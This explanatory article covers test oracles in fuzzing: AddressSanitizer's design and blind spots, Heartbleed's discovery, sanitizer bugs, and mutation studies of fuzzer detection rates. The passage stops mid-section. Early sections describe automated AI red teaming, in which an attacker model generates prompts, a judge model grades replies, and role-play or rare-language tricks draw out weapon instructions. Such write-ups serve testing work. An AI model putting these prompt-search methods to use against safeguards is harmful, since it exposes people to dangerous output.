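# Test oracles and the failures that automated search can recognise

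## What is a test oracle, and what does automated search use it for?

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed run of a system is a failure. It can be a person reading the output, a program, a comparison with a stored answer, or a language model that grades another model's reply. Every test needs one. MacIver's *(Some of) my problems with correctness research* divides a test into a test case (the concrete inputs the program runs on) and an oracle (a way of determining whether the program went wrong on those inputs).

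Computers can easily generate millions of test cases. Judging the results is much harder to automate, because it requires knowing what the program is supposed to do. Researchers call this the oracle problem. It arose in the testing of ordinary software, and it also occurs when developers use automated search to find prompts that make an AI system misbehave.

### The search loop

Fuzzing is a common form of automated search for software failures. A fuzzer is a program that runs a target on very many generated inputs and keeps those its oracle flags. It repeats four steps:

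1. Generate an input, either from a description of the input format or by altering an existing input, for instance by flipping random bits in a file.
2. Run the target on that input.
3. Apply the oracle to the run.
4. Keep the input if the oracle flags a failure; otherwise discard it.

Many fuzzers also measure coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have executed. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it to use in step 1, even if nothing failed. Coverage guides the search but doesn't determine what counts as a failure.

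Red teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its failures, and the automated version runs the same loop. A program, often a second language model, writes or alters a prompt, and the target model answers it. A judge model, which is a language model prompted or trained to decide whether another model's output is a failure, grades the answer, and the program keeps the prompts that worked. Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the chosen oracle counts as successful. This rate depends on the oracle as well as the target, so a different judge can produce a different rate for the same target.

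The two practices use the verdict differently. Many red-teaming programs feed the judge's score back into step 1, so that new prompts resemble those that scored well. The judge's mistakes then distort which prompts the program tries next, as well as the results it reports. MacIver raises a milder version of this worry about ordinary software, asking whether years of testing for trivial properties have skewed the kinds of test cases that generators produce.

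### Faults, failures and verdicts

Testers distinguish a defect from its effects. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) gives Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt's textbook definitions: a fault is a defect in the code, an error is a wrong state inside the running program, and a failure is external behaviour that departs from the requirements. A program can contain a fault for years without failing if no input triggers it. Faults are harder to locate in a neural network, since they may lie in the training data or be spread across the learned weights. The definition of a failure applies more easily, although the requirements for a chatbot are usually vaguer than those for a payroll program.

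An oracle is then a function that takes a run and returns one of three values:

oracle(run) = "failure", "no failure" or "cannot say"

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test activities to true or false. "Partial" means that the function has no value for some sequences, and for those the verdict is "cannot say". A run's inputs include the initial configuration and database contents, and its outputs include anything a tester can measure, such as running time and power consumption. The survey also allows a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. A judge model that gives a score fits this description.

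An oracle can miss a real failure, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a run in which nothing failed. Kaner takes the terms "miss" and "false alarm" from decision theory in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Kaner's example of a miss is a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and get 4. The program is plainly broken, but a check of the sum passes. The example of a false alarm is a test that expects a printed page within a minute, when another computer has just sent the same printer a long document. Adding more checks reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Kaner credits the tester Doug Hoffman with the argument that nobody can fully specify the state of a machine after a test, since the program might also have leaked memory, deleted a file or sent an email.

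Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, call an oracle sound if every run it passes is correct, so it misses no failures, and complete if it passes every correct run, so it raises no false alarms. They observe that most oracles in use aim to be complete and that few are sound. They also point out that an earlier formal theory of testing accepted as an oracle a function that passes every run, which raises no false alarms but is useless because it catches no failures.

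Users of automated search tolerate missed failures partly because it involves so many runs. At one false alarm per thousand runs, a million runs produce a thousand false reports for somebody to read, while a missed failure has no effect that anyone notices at the time.

The loop also treats "no failure" and "cannot say" the same way. A crash oracle flags a run only if the program crashes or hangs, so it cannot establish that any other run is correct. Strictly, its verdict on a run that ends normally is "cannot say". But step 4 allows only two actions, keep or discard, and the fuzzer discards in both cases. It therefore misses any real failure that receives either verdict.

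### Where the problem came from

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work William Howden published in 1978. Howden thought of an oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, and a few years later he listed forms it could take, including tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design descriptions. In this view, the tester already has the right answer and only needs to look it up.

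Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* disputed this assumption. Some programs are written because nobody knows the correct answer. Weyuker considered it unusual for a full oracle to exist or to be practical to obtain. Testers instead use partial oracles, which can reject some wrong answers without supplying the right one. In Kaner's example, few people know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 offhand, but anyone can tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

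Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, report that researchers use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably for cases where applying an oracle is infeasible. They found five families of technique for such cases. The most studied was metamorphic testing, which checks relations between several runs.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups, which correspond to four kinds of oracle.

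| Kind of oracle | What the verdict rests on | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of required behaviour | An assertion in the code that a balance never falls below zero | 317 |
| Derived | Other versions of the program, other runs, or documents | A comparison with the previous release | 245 |
| Implicit | Behaviour that is wrong in almost any program | A crash or a deadlock | 76 |
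| Human | A person's judgement, where no automatic oracle exists | A tester reading the output | 56 |

The counts come from keyword searches, so they are only a rough guide to effort. Still, they contrast with practice in automated search, which relies heavily on implicit oracles because they are convenient. A specified oracle needs a specification, and most software has none or has one that is out of date. A derived oracle needs a second version of the program or a known relation between runs. A person acting as the oracle cannot read a million outputs. An implicit oracle works on a program the tester has never seen, and checks called sanitizers help it catch silent errors by turning them into reports or crashes.

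MacIver adds that researchers often settle for oracles that catch only obviously bad behaviour because generating test cases is an interesting academic problem, whereas finding out what a given piece of software should do is tedious. MacIver, who develops the testing library Hypothesis, prefers the approach of its ancestor QuickCheck, in which the software's developer writes the oracle and the tool generates the inputs. Developers already write an oracle whenever they write a test, and they seem to mind that less than inventing the inputs. This approach gives the work to the people best placed to do it, but the tool checks only the properties that a developer thought to write down.

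### From a fault to a report

Before a search can report a failure, three things have to happen on the same run. The input must reach the faulty part of the system, the fault must change the system's behaviour, and the oracle must flag the change. The chance that a run produces a true report of a given fault is the product:

P(report) = P(reach) × P(change, given reach) × P(flag, given reach and change)

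Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the multiplication needs no assumption that the steps are independent.

The idea is older than modern fuzzing. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, estimated for each location in a program how often runs execute it, how often a typical fault there would corrupt the program's data, and how often corrupted data would alter the output. If any of the three is close to zero (Voas used an admittedly arbitrary cutoff of about one in ten thousand), a fault at that location can easily stay hidden. The method needs no oracle because it compares the outputs of altered and unaltered runs, so it doesn't estimate whether a tester would notice a changed output.

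Ammann and Offutt later made that a separate condition, called revealability. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that this condition is needed because a test can pass even when most of the program's final state is wrong, if the oracle checks only the part that is right.

Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, measured how often this happens. They made 43,577 small artificial changes to ten open-source Java projects and ran the projects' own tests. Over more than 1.1 million runs, they compared the program's state at several points with its state in an unaltered run. In one of their examples, a customer pays for a month of a subscription service, and a faulty comparison then marks the membership inactive. The test still passes because it checks that the payment went through and that the wallet is empty, but doesn't check the membership.

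All the runs in their analysis had already reached the altered code. Between 64 and 94 percent of them, depending on the project, then showed a corrupted state, and in most of those the corruption lasted to the end of the test. In nine projects, 60 to 95 percent of the runs that ended in a changed state failed their test. In the tenth, a library called jline-reader, about 75 percent of all runs ended in a changed state, but only 22 percent of all runs failed. More than half of its runs therefore ended with a visible difference that no assertion checked for. Some of those differences may not have mattered to any user, and the faults were artificial, so the gap is an upper estimate of what the tests missed. Even so, the weakness in jline-reader's tests was in their checks, since the inputs were good enough to change the final state.

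A sorting routine shows the extreme case. Suppose a programmer sorts a list by inserting its items one at a time into a growing ordered list. The code has branches for a new item that is smaller or larger than the one it is compared with, but the programmer forgot the case where the two are equal, so the code drops duplicates. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the routine returns 1, 2, 3.

A crash oracle flags nothing, since the routine always ends normally. The output is in order, so a check for order would also pass. Staats and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an oracle that checks only part of the output misses faults that show up elsewhere.

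Suppose a fuzzer generates lists of five whole numbers, each drawn at random from 1 to 10. Every list reaches the faulty comparison, and about 70 percent of the lists contain a repeated number, which makes the output wrong. The chance of a report is 1 × 0.7 × 0, which is zero. After a million runs, the routine has failed about 700,000 times and the fuzzer has kept none of the inputs. Measuring coverage would not reveal the fault either, because the fault is a missing line and the tests execute every line that exists.

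Adding a check that the output has as many items as the input raises the third factor to 1, and the fuzzer will probably report the fault within its first few runs. (A stricter check, that each item appears the same number of times in both, would also catch a routine that replaces one number with a copy of another.) If the tester has the length check but draws the numbers from a range of a billion, only about one list in a hundred million will contain a repeat, and a better generator would be well worth building. Faster machines and better generators raise only the first two factors. If the oracle never flags a class of failure, the product stays at zero, and further search for that class is useless.

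### Classes by symptom and classes by cause

"Class of failure" can mean failures that share a symptom, such as crashes, or failures that share a cause, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but the groups only partly overlap. A write past the end of a block may crash the program, quietly corrupt a result, or have no visible effect on that run, and a crash may also come from a division by zero or from running out of memory.

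An oracle works on what it can observe of a run, so it mainly recognises symptoms and needs no description of their cause. A crash oracle can therefore expose a kind of programming mistake that nobody has described, as long as the mistake makes the program crash. It will never report the sorting routine's lost items, even though forgetting the equal case is among the most familiar programming mistakes.

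The same holds for AI systems. A judge model that reliably flags instructions for building a weapon will flag them whether the prompt used role-play, a rarely spoken language or an unnamed trick. A search can therefore use an existing oracle to discover a class of failure with a new cause. But if the target model also invents legal citations and the judge's instructions cover only weapons, the search can produce thousands of invented citations without recording any as failures.

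## What does a fuzzer count as a failure?

A fuzzer with a crash oracle detects crashes through the operating system, which stops a program that touches memory it has no permission to use and passes back a return code. Fuzzing tools usually detect these crashes by checking this code, according to The Fuzzing Project's *Beginner's Guide to Fuzzing*. The check takes little computation, but it misses many memory errors.

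C and C++ programs read and write memory by numerical address, and neither language checks that an address lies inside the array or other object the programmer meant. The processor checks only whether the program may access the page containing the address, and a page usually holds 4,096 bytes. If a 40-byte array sits in the middle of a page, a read just past its end lands on the same page, so the processor returns whatever bytes are there and the program carries on. The program crashes only if the bad address falls on a page it may not access. A bad write to an accessible page likewise causes no immediate crash, but it may corrupt data and cause a crash later, far from the fault.

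Some older tools use page protection to catch more errors. Electric Fence and Duma put each block of memory on its own page and forbid access to the next page, so that running off the end of the block causes a crash. This uses a lot of memory. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues report in *AddressSanitizer* (2012) that 12 of 18 benchmark programs ran out of memory under Duma. Their tool, AddressSanitizer (ASan), checks every memory access in software instead.

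### How AddressSanitizer works

ASan keeps a second record, the shadow memory, of which bytes the program may use at the moment. One shadow byte describes eight bytes of ordinary memory. That is enough because blocks of memory begin at multiples of eight, so within any aligned group of eight bytes the usable ones come first. A group can therefore be in only nine states, with anything from none to all eight of its bytes usable. The shadow byte holds:

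- 0 if all eight bytes are usable
- a number k from 1 to 7 if only the first k bytes are usable
- a negative number if no byte is usable, with different numbers for freed memory and for different kinds of padding

To find the shadow byte for an address, the program divides the address by eight, drops the remainder and adds a constant:

shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset

The compiler inserts this calculation before the program's reads and writes, followed by a check. An access to eight bytes at once passes only if the shadow byte is 0. For an access to 1, 2 or 4 bytes, the inserted code reports an error if

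k ≠ 0 and (address mod 8) + size > k

where k is the value of the shadow byte and "address mod 8" is the position within the group. A negative k always meets this condition. After a report, the program stops, so the fuzzer can keep its crash oracle. (The Fuzzing Project advises testers to set an option that makes ASan abort, because a fuzzer that looks only at return codes may otherwise overlook the report.)

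The check would miss an access just past the end of an array if another object began there, so ASan also changes the layout of memory. It replaces the standard functions for allocating and freeing memory with versions that put padding, or "redzones", around each block and mark the padding as unusable. The compiler adds similar redzones around global variables and each function's local variables. When the program frees a block, ASan marks it as unusable and places it in quarantine, a queue that delays its reuse, so the check catches any access through an old pointer while the block is there. By default, the 2012 version used 128-byte redzones around allocated blocks and a 256-megabyte quarantine.

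### A 40-byte array

Take an array *a* of ten 4-byte integers, which occupies addresses 8000 to 8039. Let the redzones have their minimum size of 32 bytes, and let a second array, *b*, come next. Leaving out the constant offset, the shadow memory looks like this:

| Addresses | Contents | Shadow bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–8039 | array *a* | 1000–1004 | 0 |
| 8040–8071 | redzone | 1005–1008 | negative |
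| 8072–8111 | array *b* | 1009–1013 | 0 |

The last valid element is a[9]. If the program tries to read a[10], it accesses the four bytes starting at address 8040. ASan divides that address by eight to find shadow byte 1005, which holds a negative value, so it reports an error.

If the program reads a[20], ASan checks shadow byte 1010 for address 8080. That byte is 0, so ASan allows the read and the program gets b[2]. ASan records whether a byte is usable, but not which object a pointer should stay inside. With a larger redzone of 128 bytes, *b* would begin at 8168 and ASan would flag a[20], but it would miss a[42], which would read the first element of *b*.

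ASan can miss the same overflow when the array is part of a structure, a single object with several named fields. A customer record might hold the last ten payments at addresses 8000 to 8039, a credit limit at 8040 and an account number at 8044. A write to a[10] then overwrites the credit limit. ASan flagged this address before, but the whole record is now one live object with no padding inside it, so shadow byte 1005 is 0 and the write passes. Wimberley (2013), in *Bypassing AddressSanitizer*, demonstrated the problem with neighbouring buffers in one structure and argued that some such overflows are very hard to prevent without giving up compatibility with existing code. Vyukov (2016), in *Sanitizers*, a talk about Google's testing tools, includes overflows within an object among the errors ASan can also detect. LLVM, the compiler project that maintains ASan, does not include them in the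 main list of detectable errors in its documentation, *AddressSanitizer*.

Serebryany and colleagues describe two more kinds of error that ASan can miss. The first is an access that starts inside an array and runs past its end. A 4-byte write at address 8038 covers two bytes of the array and two bytes of the redzone, but ASan checks only shadow byte 1004, which is 0. They left this unfixed because every remedy they considered slowed down ordinary accesses. The second is a use of memory long after it was freed. If a program frees a block and then allocates and frees another 256 megabytes, the first block leaves the quarantine and a new object may take its place. An old pointer can then read the new object's data without triggering a report. *LiteRSan* (2025), which proposes a lighter tool for Rust, still lists this second problem among ASan's limitations.

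When a function copied or filled a long stretch of memory, the 2012 version checked only the first and last byte, so it could miss a copy that ran across a redzone and ended inside another live object.

The designers treated false alarms differently. They met several kinds during development and fixed them all. In one case, the compiler merged reads of two nearby bytes into a single 4-byte read, which touched a byte beyond the object. ASan flagged the program even though it was correct, so they partly disabled that optimisation whenever ASan is on, which makes programs somewhat slower. In the terms of Staats and colleagues, ASan aims for completeness but not soundness.

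How much the blind spots matter depends on the program. Serebryany and colleagues found that larger redzones and a longer quarantine uncovered no more bugs in the Chromium browser than the default settings did. This suggests overflows just beyond the padding were uncommon there. The test couldn't show how common overflows between fields were, because padding around an object doesn't expose overflows inside it.

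In its first ten months on Chromium, ASan found more than 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 uses of freed memory and 73 overflows of allocated blocks. These reports came mainly from fuzzing and from regular runs of the browser's unit tests. The unit tests show the oracle's effect more clearly, because their inputs already existed and only the oracle was new.

### The price of a stronger oracle

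On a standard set of C and C++ benchmarks, ASan slowed programs down by 73 percent on average and raised their memory use to 3.4 times the original. Serebryany and colleagues measured this with 32-byte redzones and no quarantine, and without recording where each block was allocated. They say a larger quarantine uses more memory but doesn't affect speed. Valgrind, an older tool that needs no recompilation, made programs about 20 times slower, although it detects a different set of errors.

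Sanitizers cause a larger slowdown in fuzzing, which consists of a great many short runs. In *Sand*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2024) saved a million fuzzer-generated inputs for each of 12 programs and timed the programs on them with and without sanitizers. ASan reduced the number of runs per second by a factor of 3.6. A tester who turns it on is therefore somewhat less likely to reach a fault in a given time, but much more likely to flag a fault that is reached.

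Kong and colleagues tried to avoid this choice. Their fuzzer runs the ordinary program first and repeats a run under the sanitizer only if the input executed a combination of code sections that no earlier input had. Fewer than 2 percent of inputs qualified. In 24 hours the method found 51 percent more bugs than fuzzing with sanitizers on every run. But it also introduces a new way to miss bugs, because a faulty run that executes a combination already seen is not repeated under the sanitizer. They measured this in fewer than 4 percent of the runs that triggered a bug.

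### The other sanitizers

ASan deals with where a program reads and writes. Other standard sanitizers insert different checks:

- MemorySanitizer (MSan) reports the use of memory that the program never filled with a value.
- ThreadSanitizer (TSan) reports data races, in which two parts of a program running at the same time access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it.
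- UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) reports several operations to which the C standard assigns no meaning, such as dividing by zero or adding two integers whose sum is too large to store.

Using all of these sanitizers takes more computing time than using one. Kong and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.0 times for UBSan and about 46 times for MSan. The standard versions of ASan and MSan also can't share a build, because both rely on the same shadow structure, so a tester who wants both has to fuzz two versions of the program.

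The developers of each sanitizer had to decide what counts as an error before anyone could search for it. The 2017 C standard lists 219 kinds of undefined behaviour, and *UBFUZZ* (Li and Su, 2024) points out that sanitizers support only some of them. For example, no existing sanitizer checked whether a program computes a size by subtracting pointers to two different objects. Within its class of errors, a sanitizer is very general. ASan can flag a use of freed memory in a browser or a video decoder without any information about web pages or video. But no sanitizer in the list would flag the sorting routine that drops duplicates, because a program can lose data using only legal operations. Sanitizers for non-memory errors, such as injecting commands into a database query, also need their own definition of an error.

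A sanitizer also lets a fuzzer detect errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, ASan reports a write past the end of an array in the same way whether or not the write would have had any visible effect.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. In 2014, researchers at two companies independently discovered that it had been exposing servers' memory for two years. The bug was in a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the message's actual length. Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017) gives the example of a client that sends the word "bird" and asks for 500 characters. The server returns the four letters, followed by whatever comes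 next in its memory.

One request could extract up to 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could repeat it indefinitely. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company and one of the bug's two finders, explained the problem on a website, *The Heartbleed Bug*. The company's staff had attacked their own servers and obtained secret keys, passwords and emails without leaving any abnormal entry in the logs. The server had sent a reply and kept running, so a crash oracle would not have detected the failure.

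Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the fault by reading the code. In an October 2014 podcast interview with Gray and Boileau, *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*, he described the work as a laborious line-by-line audit. Other bugs in encryption software earlier that year had prompted the audit. He used no test oracle in the usual sense, because he recognised a fault in the source code rather than a failure in a run.

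The Codenomicon team did find it by testing. On 3 April 2014, its engineers were working on SafeGuard, a new feature of their commercial fuzzer that looks for privacy leaks, failed certificate checks and ways around authentication. In Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*, one of them, Antti Karjalainen, says he noticed an unusually large reply and tried a different test with a colleague, Riku Hietamäki. The server then returned as much of its memory as they had requested. Synopsys, which Codenomicon later became part of, reports that the size of the replies was the only sign at first. It adds that the fuzzer caught this immediately and that a person could hardly have spotted it among hundreds of thousands of lines of logs. Synopsys was selling the fuzzer, and Karjalainen's account gives the engineers a larger part, but both accounts agree that the sign was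 the size of the replies.

A heartbeat reply should repeat the message it answers, so a reply much longer than the request is wrong whatever it contains. Sovanto (2014), in *Heartbleed*, a set of slides from Finland's national cyber security centre, describes a small Codenomicon program that used this as an oracle by sending a heartbeat and checking the length of the response. The centre built its own version and spot-checked large websites, looking only at how much data came back. Finding out how serious the leak was took more work. Sovanto's team had extracted a private key from a test server's memory about six hours after receiving the first tool for reproducing the bug. Sovanto also mentions many bugs in later scanners that made them pass vulnerable systems.

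A year after the disclosure, Hanno Boeck, a journalist who also ran a project to promote fuzzing, tested whether a general-purpose fuzzer would have found the bug (*How Heartbleed could've been found*, 2015). He compiled the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with ASan. The fuzzer, american fuzzy lop, could only supply input as files, but the bug was in code that handles network connections. Boeck therefore wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL set up an encrypted connection with each other inside a single process. The fuzzer altered the first message of this exchange, guided by coverage.

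After about six hours, the fuzzer reported a crash. According to ASan's report, the function that processes heartbeats had tried to copy 32,768 bytes, and the first illegal byte was immediately after the end of a 17,736-byte block. The server was still waiting for the client's opening message. Boeck had not described the heartbeat feature to the fuzzer, so it had produced a heartbeat request by altering an ordinary greeting.

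Boeck's experiment is good evidence about the oracle, because most reads past the end of a block don't crash a program, and this one did only because of ASan. It is weaker evidence that testers in 2014 would have found the bug. Boeck tried not to use any special knowledge, but still chose a version and a part of OpenSSL that were known to contain the bug. American fuzzy lop was also little known before Heartbleed became public, and Boeck recalls failing to make an earlier version work with ASan. However, Kostya Serebryany, first author on the ASan paper, repeated the result faster with a different fuzzer.

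OpenSSL manages some of its own memory, but this didn't interfere with ASan because OpenSSL still called the standard allocation function for each new block. Boeck had expected a problem and at first switched the feature off, because a program that divides one large block into many small objects can hide their boundaries from ASan.

The length check and ASan detect the same bug using different information. The length check works without the server's source code, but whoever writes it has to know what a heartbeat reply should look like. ASan needs no knowledge of the protocol, but it does need a special build of the program. If the secrets had been stored in the same block of memory as the message, ASan would have missed the leak, while the length check would still have flagged it.

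### Errors in the sanitizers themselves

Sanitizers have faults of their own. Li and Su searched the bug trackers of GCC and LLVM, the two main compilers for C and C++, and found only 29 reports about the correctness of sanitizers in five years. Of these, 66 percent concerned false alarms. This doesn't mean false alarms were more common than missed errors, because a false alarm gives the developer a report to investigate, whereas a missed error looks exactly like a correct run. False alarms are also easy to look for, since any report on a program known to be valid must be one.

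To look for misses, Li and Su needed programs that were certain to contain an error. They ran valid programs from a random generator and recorded where each program's objects lay in memory and what values its variables took. They then inserted a statement that changed one value just enough to cause a chosen error. In one program, a pointer referred to the start of an 8-byte array and the index *k* was 0. They inserted "k = 2", which moved the access to the first byte beyond the array. The access had to be close to the array because ASan can detect such an overflow only within about 32 bytes of it.

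The next step was to compile each program with both compilers at five levels of optimisation and compare the results. If one version reported the error and another didn't, the sanitizer that missed it might be at fault. But an optimising compiler may also delete the faulty operation, for instance because the program never uses its result, and then the compiled program no longer contains an error to detect.

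Li and Su distinguished the two cases with an oracle they named crash-site mapping. A debugger finds the source position where the reporting version stopped, then checks whether the silent version also executes code from that position. If it does, the faulty operation is still there and the sanitizer has probably missed it. If not, the method treats the difference as an effect of optimisation and drops the case.

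In one trial, 1,000 valid programs yielded 13,872 faulty ones, of which 6,567 produced conflicting results. Crash-site mapping kept 58 of these, and Li and Su confirmed by hand that all 58 were sanitizer errors. They also examined 200 of the dropped cases and found no sanitizer errors, but that sample is too small to show that the method misses few. The true rate of sanitizer errors among the 6,500 or so dropped cases could still be around 1.5 percent, or roughly 100 overlooked errors.

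Over five months, the tool generated about 130 million programs, and Li and Su reported 31 bugs in ASan, UBSan and MSan. Twenty-nine were misses, and in the other two the sanitizer gave wrong details about a real error. When they published, developers had confirmed 20 of the reports, fixed 6 and rejected 1. Some of the causes were strikingly small:

- GCC's ASan sometimes failed to insert a check before a memory access at higher levels of optimisation.
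- LLVM's UBSan missed a write through an empty pointer when the programmer wrote "++(*a)", but caught it when the programmer wrote the equivalent "*a += 1".
- LLVM's MSan treated the result of subtracting 1 from an unset variable as if the program had set it.

Many of the bugs had been present in every stable release that Li and Su tried, and existing tests had not revealed them. Li and Su also ran 16,344 faulty programs from the Juliet suite, a standard collection for evaluating error detectors, and none exposed a miss of this kind. About a million programs from each of two other generators exposed none either.

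Their method needs at least one version of a sanitizer to report the error. If both compilers make the same mistake at every level of optimisation, their results don't conflict and the method misses it.

Later work has found similar problems by other means. During an audit, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits found a real bug that ASan had missed, which led them to contribute dozens of changes to LLVM (*Understanding AddressSanitizer*, 2024). Vintila, Zieris and Horsch tested a range of sanitizers and found that several detect less than their designs should allow, because the implementations are incomplete or faulty (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, 2025).

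## How much do crash detectors miss?

A fuzzer's bug reports list only the failures its oracle flagged, so they can't show how many it missed. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 reports from OSS-Fuzz, a free service in which Google continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Just over half concerned timeouts, exhausted memory and other faults that mainly stop a program from working. Most of the rest were errors that sanitizers detect, such as integer overflows. Only about 7 percent were failed assertions, which require a developer to have specified how that particular program should behave. If the same programs also returned wrong answers without failing an assertion, the reports would not include those errors.

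To count misses, researchers need failures known independently of the fuzzer. They can plant faults or collect bugs that people found by other means.

### Planting 141,278 faults

In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) planted faults by making small changes to programs, then counted how many the fuzzers detected. Du and colleagues used the same method, called mutation analysis, in their study of Java tests, but those tests contained assertions, whereas the fuzzers had only a crash oracle.

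Görz and colleagues used 31 kinds of change. Some imitate ordinary slips, such as replacing "<" with ">=" or leaving out a function call. Others imitate known types of security vulnerability, for instance by altering how a program allocates or frees memory. Applying each change wherever it fitted in seven test targets gave 141,278 faults. (Two of the targets are different parts of one library, c-ares, so its 4,822 faults count twice.)

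Görz and colleagues tested the faults in two stages. First, each fuzzer ran on the unaltered program 13 times, for 48 hours each time. They took the run with the median coverage and replayed its saved inputs on the faulty versions. Each fuzzer then had another hour, starting from those inputs, to find the faults that were still undetected. To save time, they put faults that seemed unlikely to interact into one version. A fault counted as detected if the fuzzer reported a crashing input and a rerun confirmed that the original program ended normally on that input while the faulty version ended differently. Comparing four fuzzers this way took about 16 years of processor time.

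AFL++, a successor to the fuzzer Boeck used on Heartbleed, did best. It executed 30.9 percent of the faults and detected 28.3 percent of those, which is 8.8 percent of the total. The results for AFL++ varied between targets:

| Target | Planted faults | Reached | Detected, of those reached | Detected, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| re2 (regular expressions) | 21,407 | 54% | 39% | 21% |
| guetzli (JPEG encoder) | 22,961 | 58% | 27% | 16% |
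| curl (data transfer) | 29,118 | 40% | 23% | 9% |
| c-ares, reply parsing | 4,822 | 20% | 33% | 7% |
| woff2 (fonts) | 40,914 | 14% | 20% | 3% |
| libevent (event notification) | 17,234 | 2% | 19% | 0.5% |
| c-ares, query creation | 4,822 | 2% | 23% | 0.4% |
| All | 141,278 | 30.9% | 28.3% | 8.8% |

The share of faults that the fuzzer reached differs by a factor of about 30 between targets, partly because a fuzzer can only reach code that its test driver calls, and a driver for one function leaves most of a library unexecuted. The share of reached faults that the crash oracle detected differs only by a factor of two, and in every target the oracle missed most of them.

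Running more fuzzers, or running them for longer, barely helped. The four fuzzers together detected 9.2 percent of all faults, and AFL++ alone detected about 95 percent of those. When Görz and colleagues ran each fuzzer for 24 hours on each of 690 faults that had gone undetected, the fuzzers detected three of them.

A stronger oracle, AddressSanitizer (ASan), helped somewhat more. With ASan, AFL++ detected 34.2 percent of the faults it reached, but the share of all faults it detected rose only from 8.8 to 9.1 percent. One target, guetzli, accounts for much of the difference. The number of faults AFL++ reached in guetzli fell from 13,249 to 7,044, probably because ASan slows programs down. In the other six targets, the share of all faults detected rose from 7.4 to 9.0 percent. Even there, almost two thirds of the faults AFL++ reached went undetected.

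Some of the undetected faults may have been harmless, so Görz and colleagues examined by hand a random sample of 100 that had survived the 24-hour runs. Eleven did not change what the program does, just as deleting a cache check can slow a program without changing its answers. Five might have led to a crash. The other 84 changed the program's behaviour in a way that a crash oracle was unlikely to notice. With a sample of 100, the true share of this last group could be anywhere from about 75 to 90 percent, and small targets carried more weight in the sample than in the full set, but most of the survivors were clearly real faults.

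### A perfect oracle or perfect coverage

These figures allow a rough comparison between improving the oracle and improving the search. The overall result for AFL++ is a product:

0.309 (reached) × 0.283 (detected, given reached) ≈ 0.088

If AFL++ kept its coverage but had a perfect oracle, the second factor would rise to at most 1, and AFL++ would detect at most 30.9 percent of all faults. That figure falls to 28.5 percent if 11 percent of the faults it reached and missed are harmless, as in the sample. If it kept the crash oracle but executed every fault, the first factor would rise to 1, and AFL++ would detect 28.3 percent.

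Either improvement would roughly triple the number of detected faults, and either one alone would still leave more than two thirds undetected.

The first figure, 28.5 percent, is based on the assumption that a fuzzer makes a faulty line misbehave whenever it executes that line. This isn't always true, so the figure is probably too high. The second figure is based on the assumption that faults in the unreached code would cause crashes as often as faults in the reached code, which the experiment couldn't test.

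The tie is also an average over very different programs. In libevent, a perfect oracle with the present coverage could detect at most 2 percent of the faults, while perfect coverage with the present oracle would detect about 19 percent, so a tester would gain more there by writing more drivers first. In re2, the figures are 54 percent for a perfect oracle and 39 percent for perfect coverage.

### How well planted faults represent real ones

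To check whether the faults they inserted resembled real ones, Görz and colleagues examined the 100 most recent publicly listed vulnerabilities whose fixes changed C or C++ code on GitHub. In 71 cases, at least one of their 31 kinds of code change would bring the vulnerability back.

Some of the matches are exact. One fix required a size to be at least 4, and a planted fault that changes the 4 to 0 restores the original bug and does nothing else. Others are looser. Many fixes add a check that rejects invalid input, and the matching planted fault reverses the check. The program then accepts invalid input, as it did before the fix, but it also rejects valid input, which a developer would notice much sooner than the original vulnerability.

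The 8.8 percent is not an estimate of the share of real vulnerabilities that fuzzers find. Most recent vulnerabilities resemble some planted fault, but it doesn't follow that most planted faults resemble vulnerabilities. Making every change wherever it fits gives common mistakes the same weight as ones that programmers hardly ever make. It also includes faults that ordinary use would expose within minutes, such as one that makes every download fail.

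*Mutation Analysis* (2022), which argues for using the method on fuzzers, claims only that the number of surviving planted faults should rank programs correctly by how many real defects remain, without giving the number itself. It reasons that developers would already have found and fixed the real defects of any kind the tests could detect. (The paper calls crash oracles "sound but not complete"; Staats and colleagues use those two words the other way round.) Görz and colleagues likewise regard their detection rate mainly as a way to compare tools. The hand check probably carries over to real software better than the rate does, because it concerns the reason for the misses, which is that most changes to what a program computes don't make it crash.

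### Bugs that cost money

Smart contracts provide evidence from real bugs. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and holds or transfers money. A wrong result often lets somebody take the money, so a fault that would only be a nuisance in other software can be a serious vulnerability.

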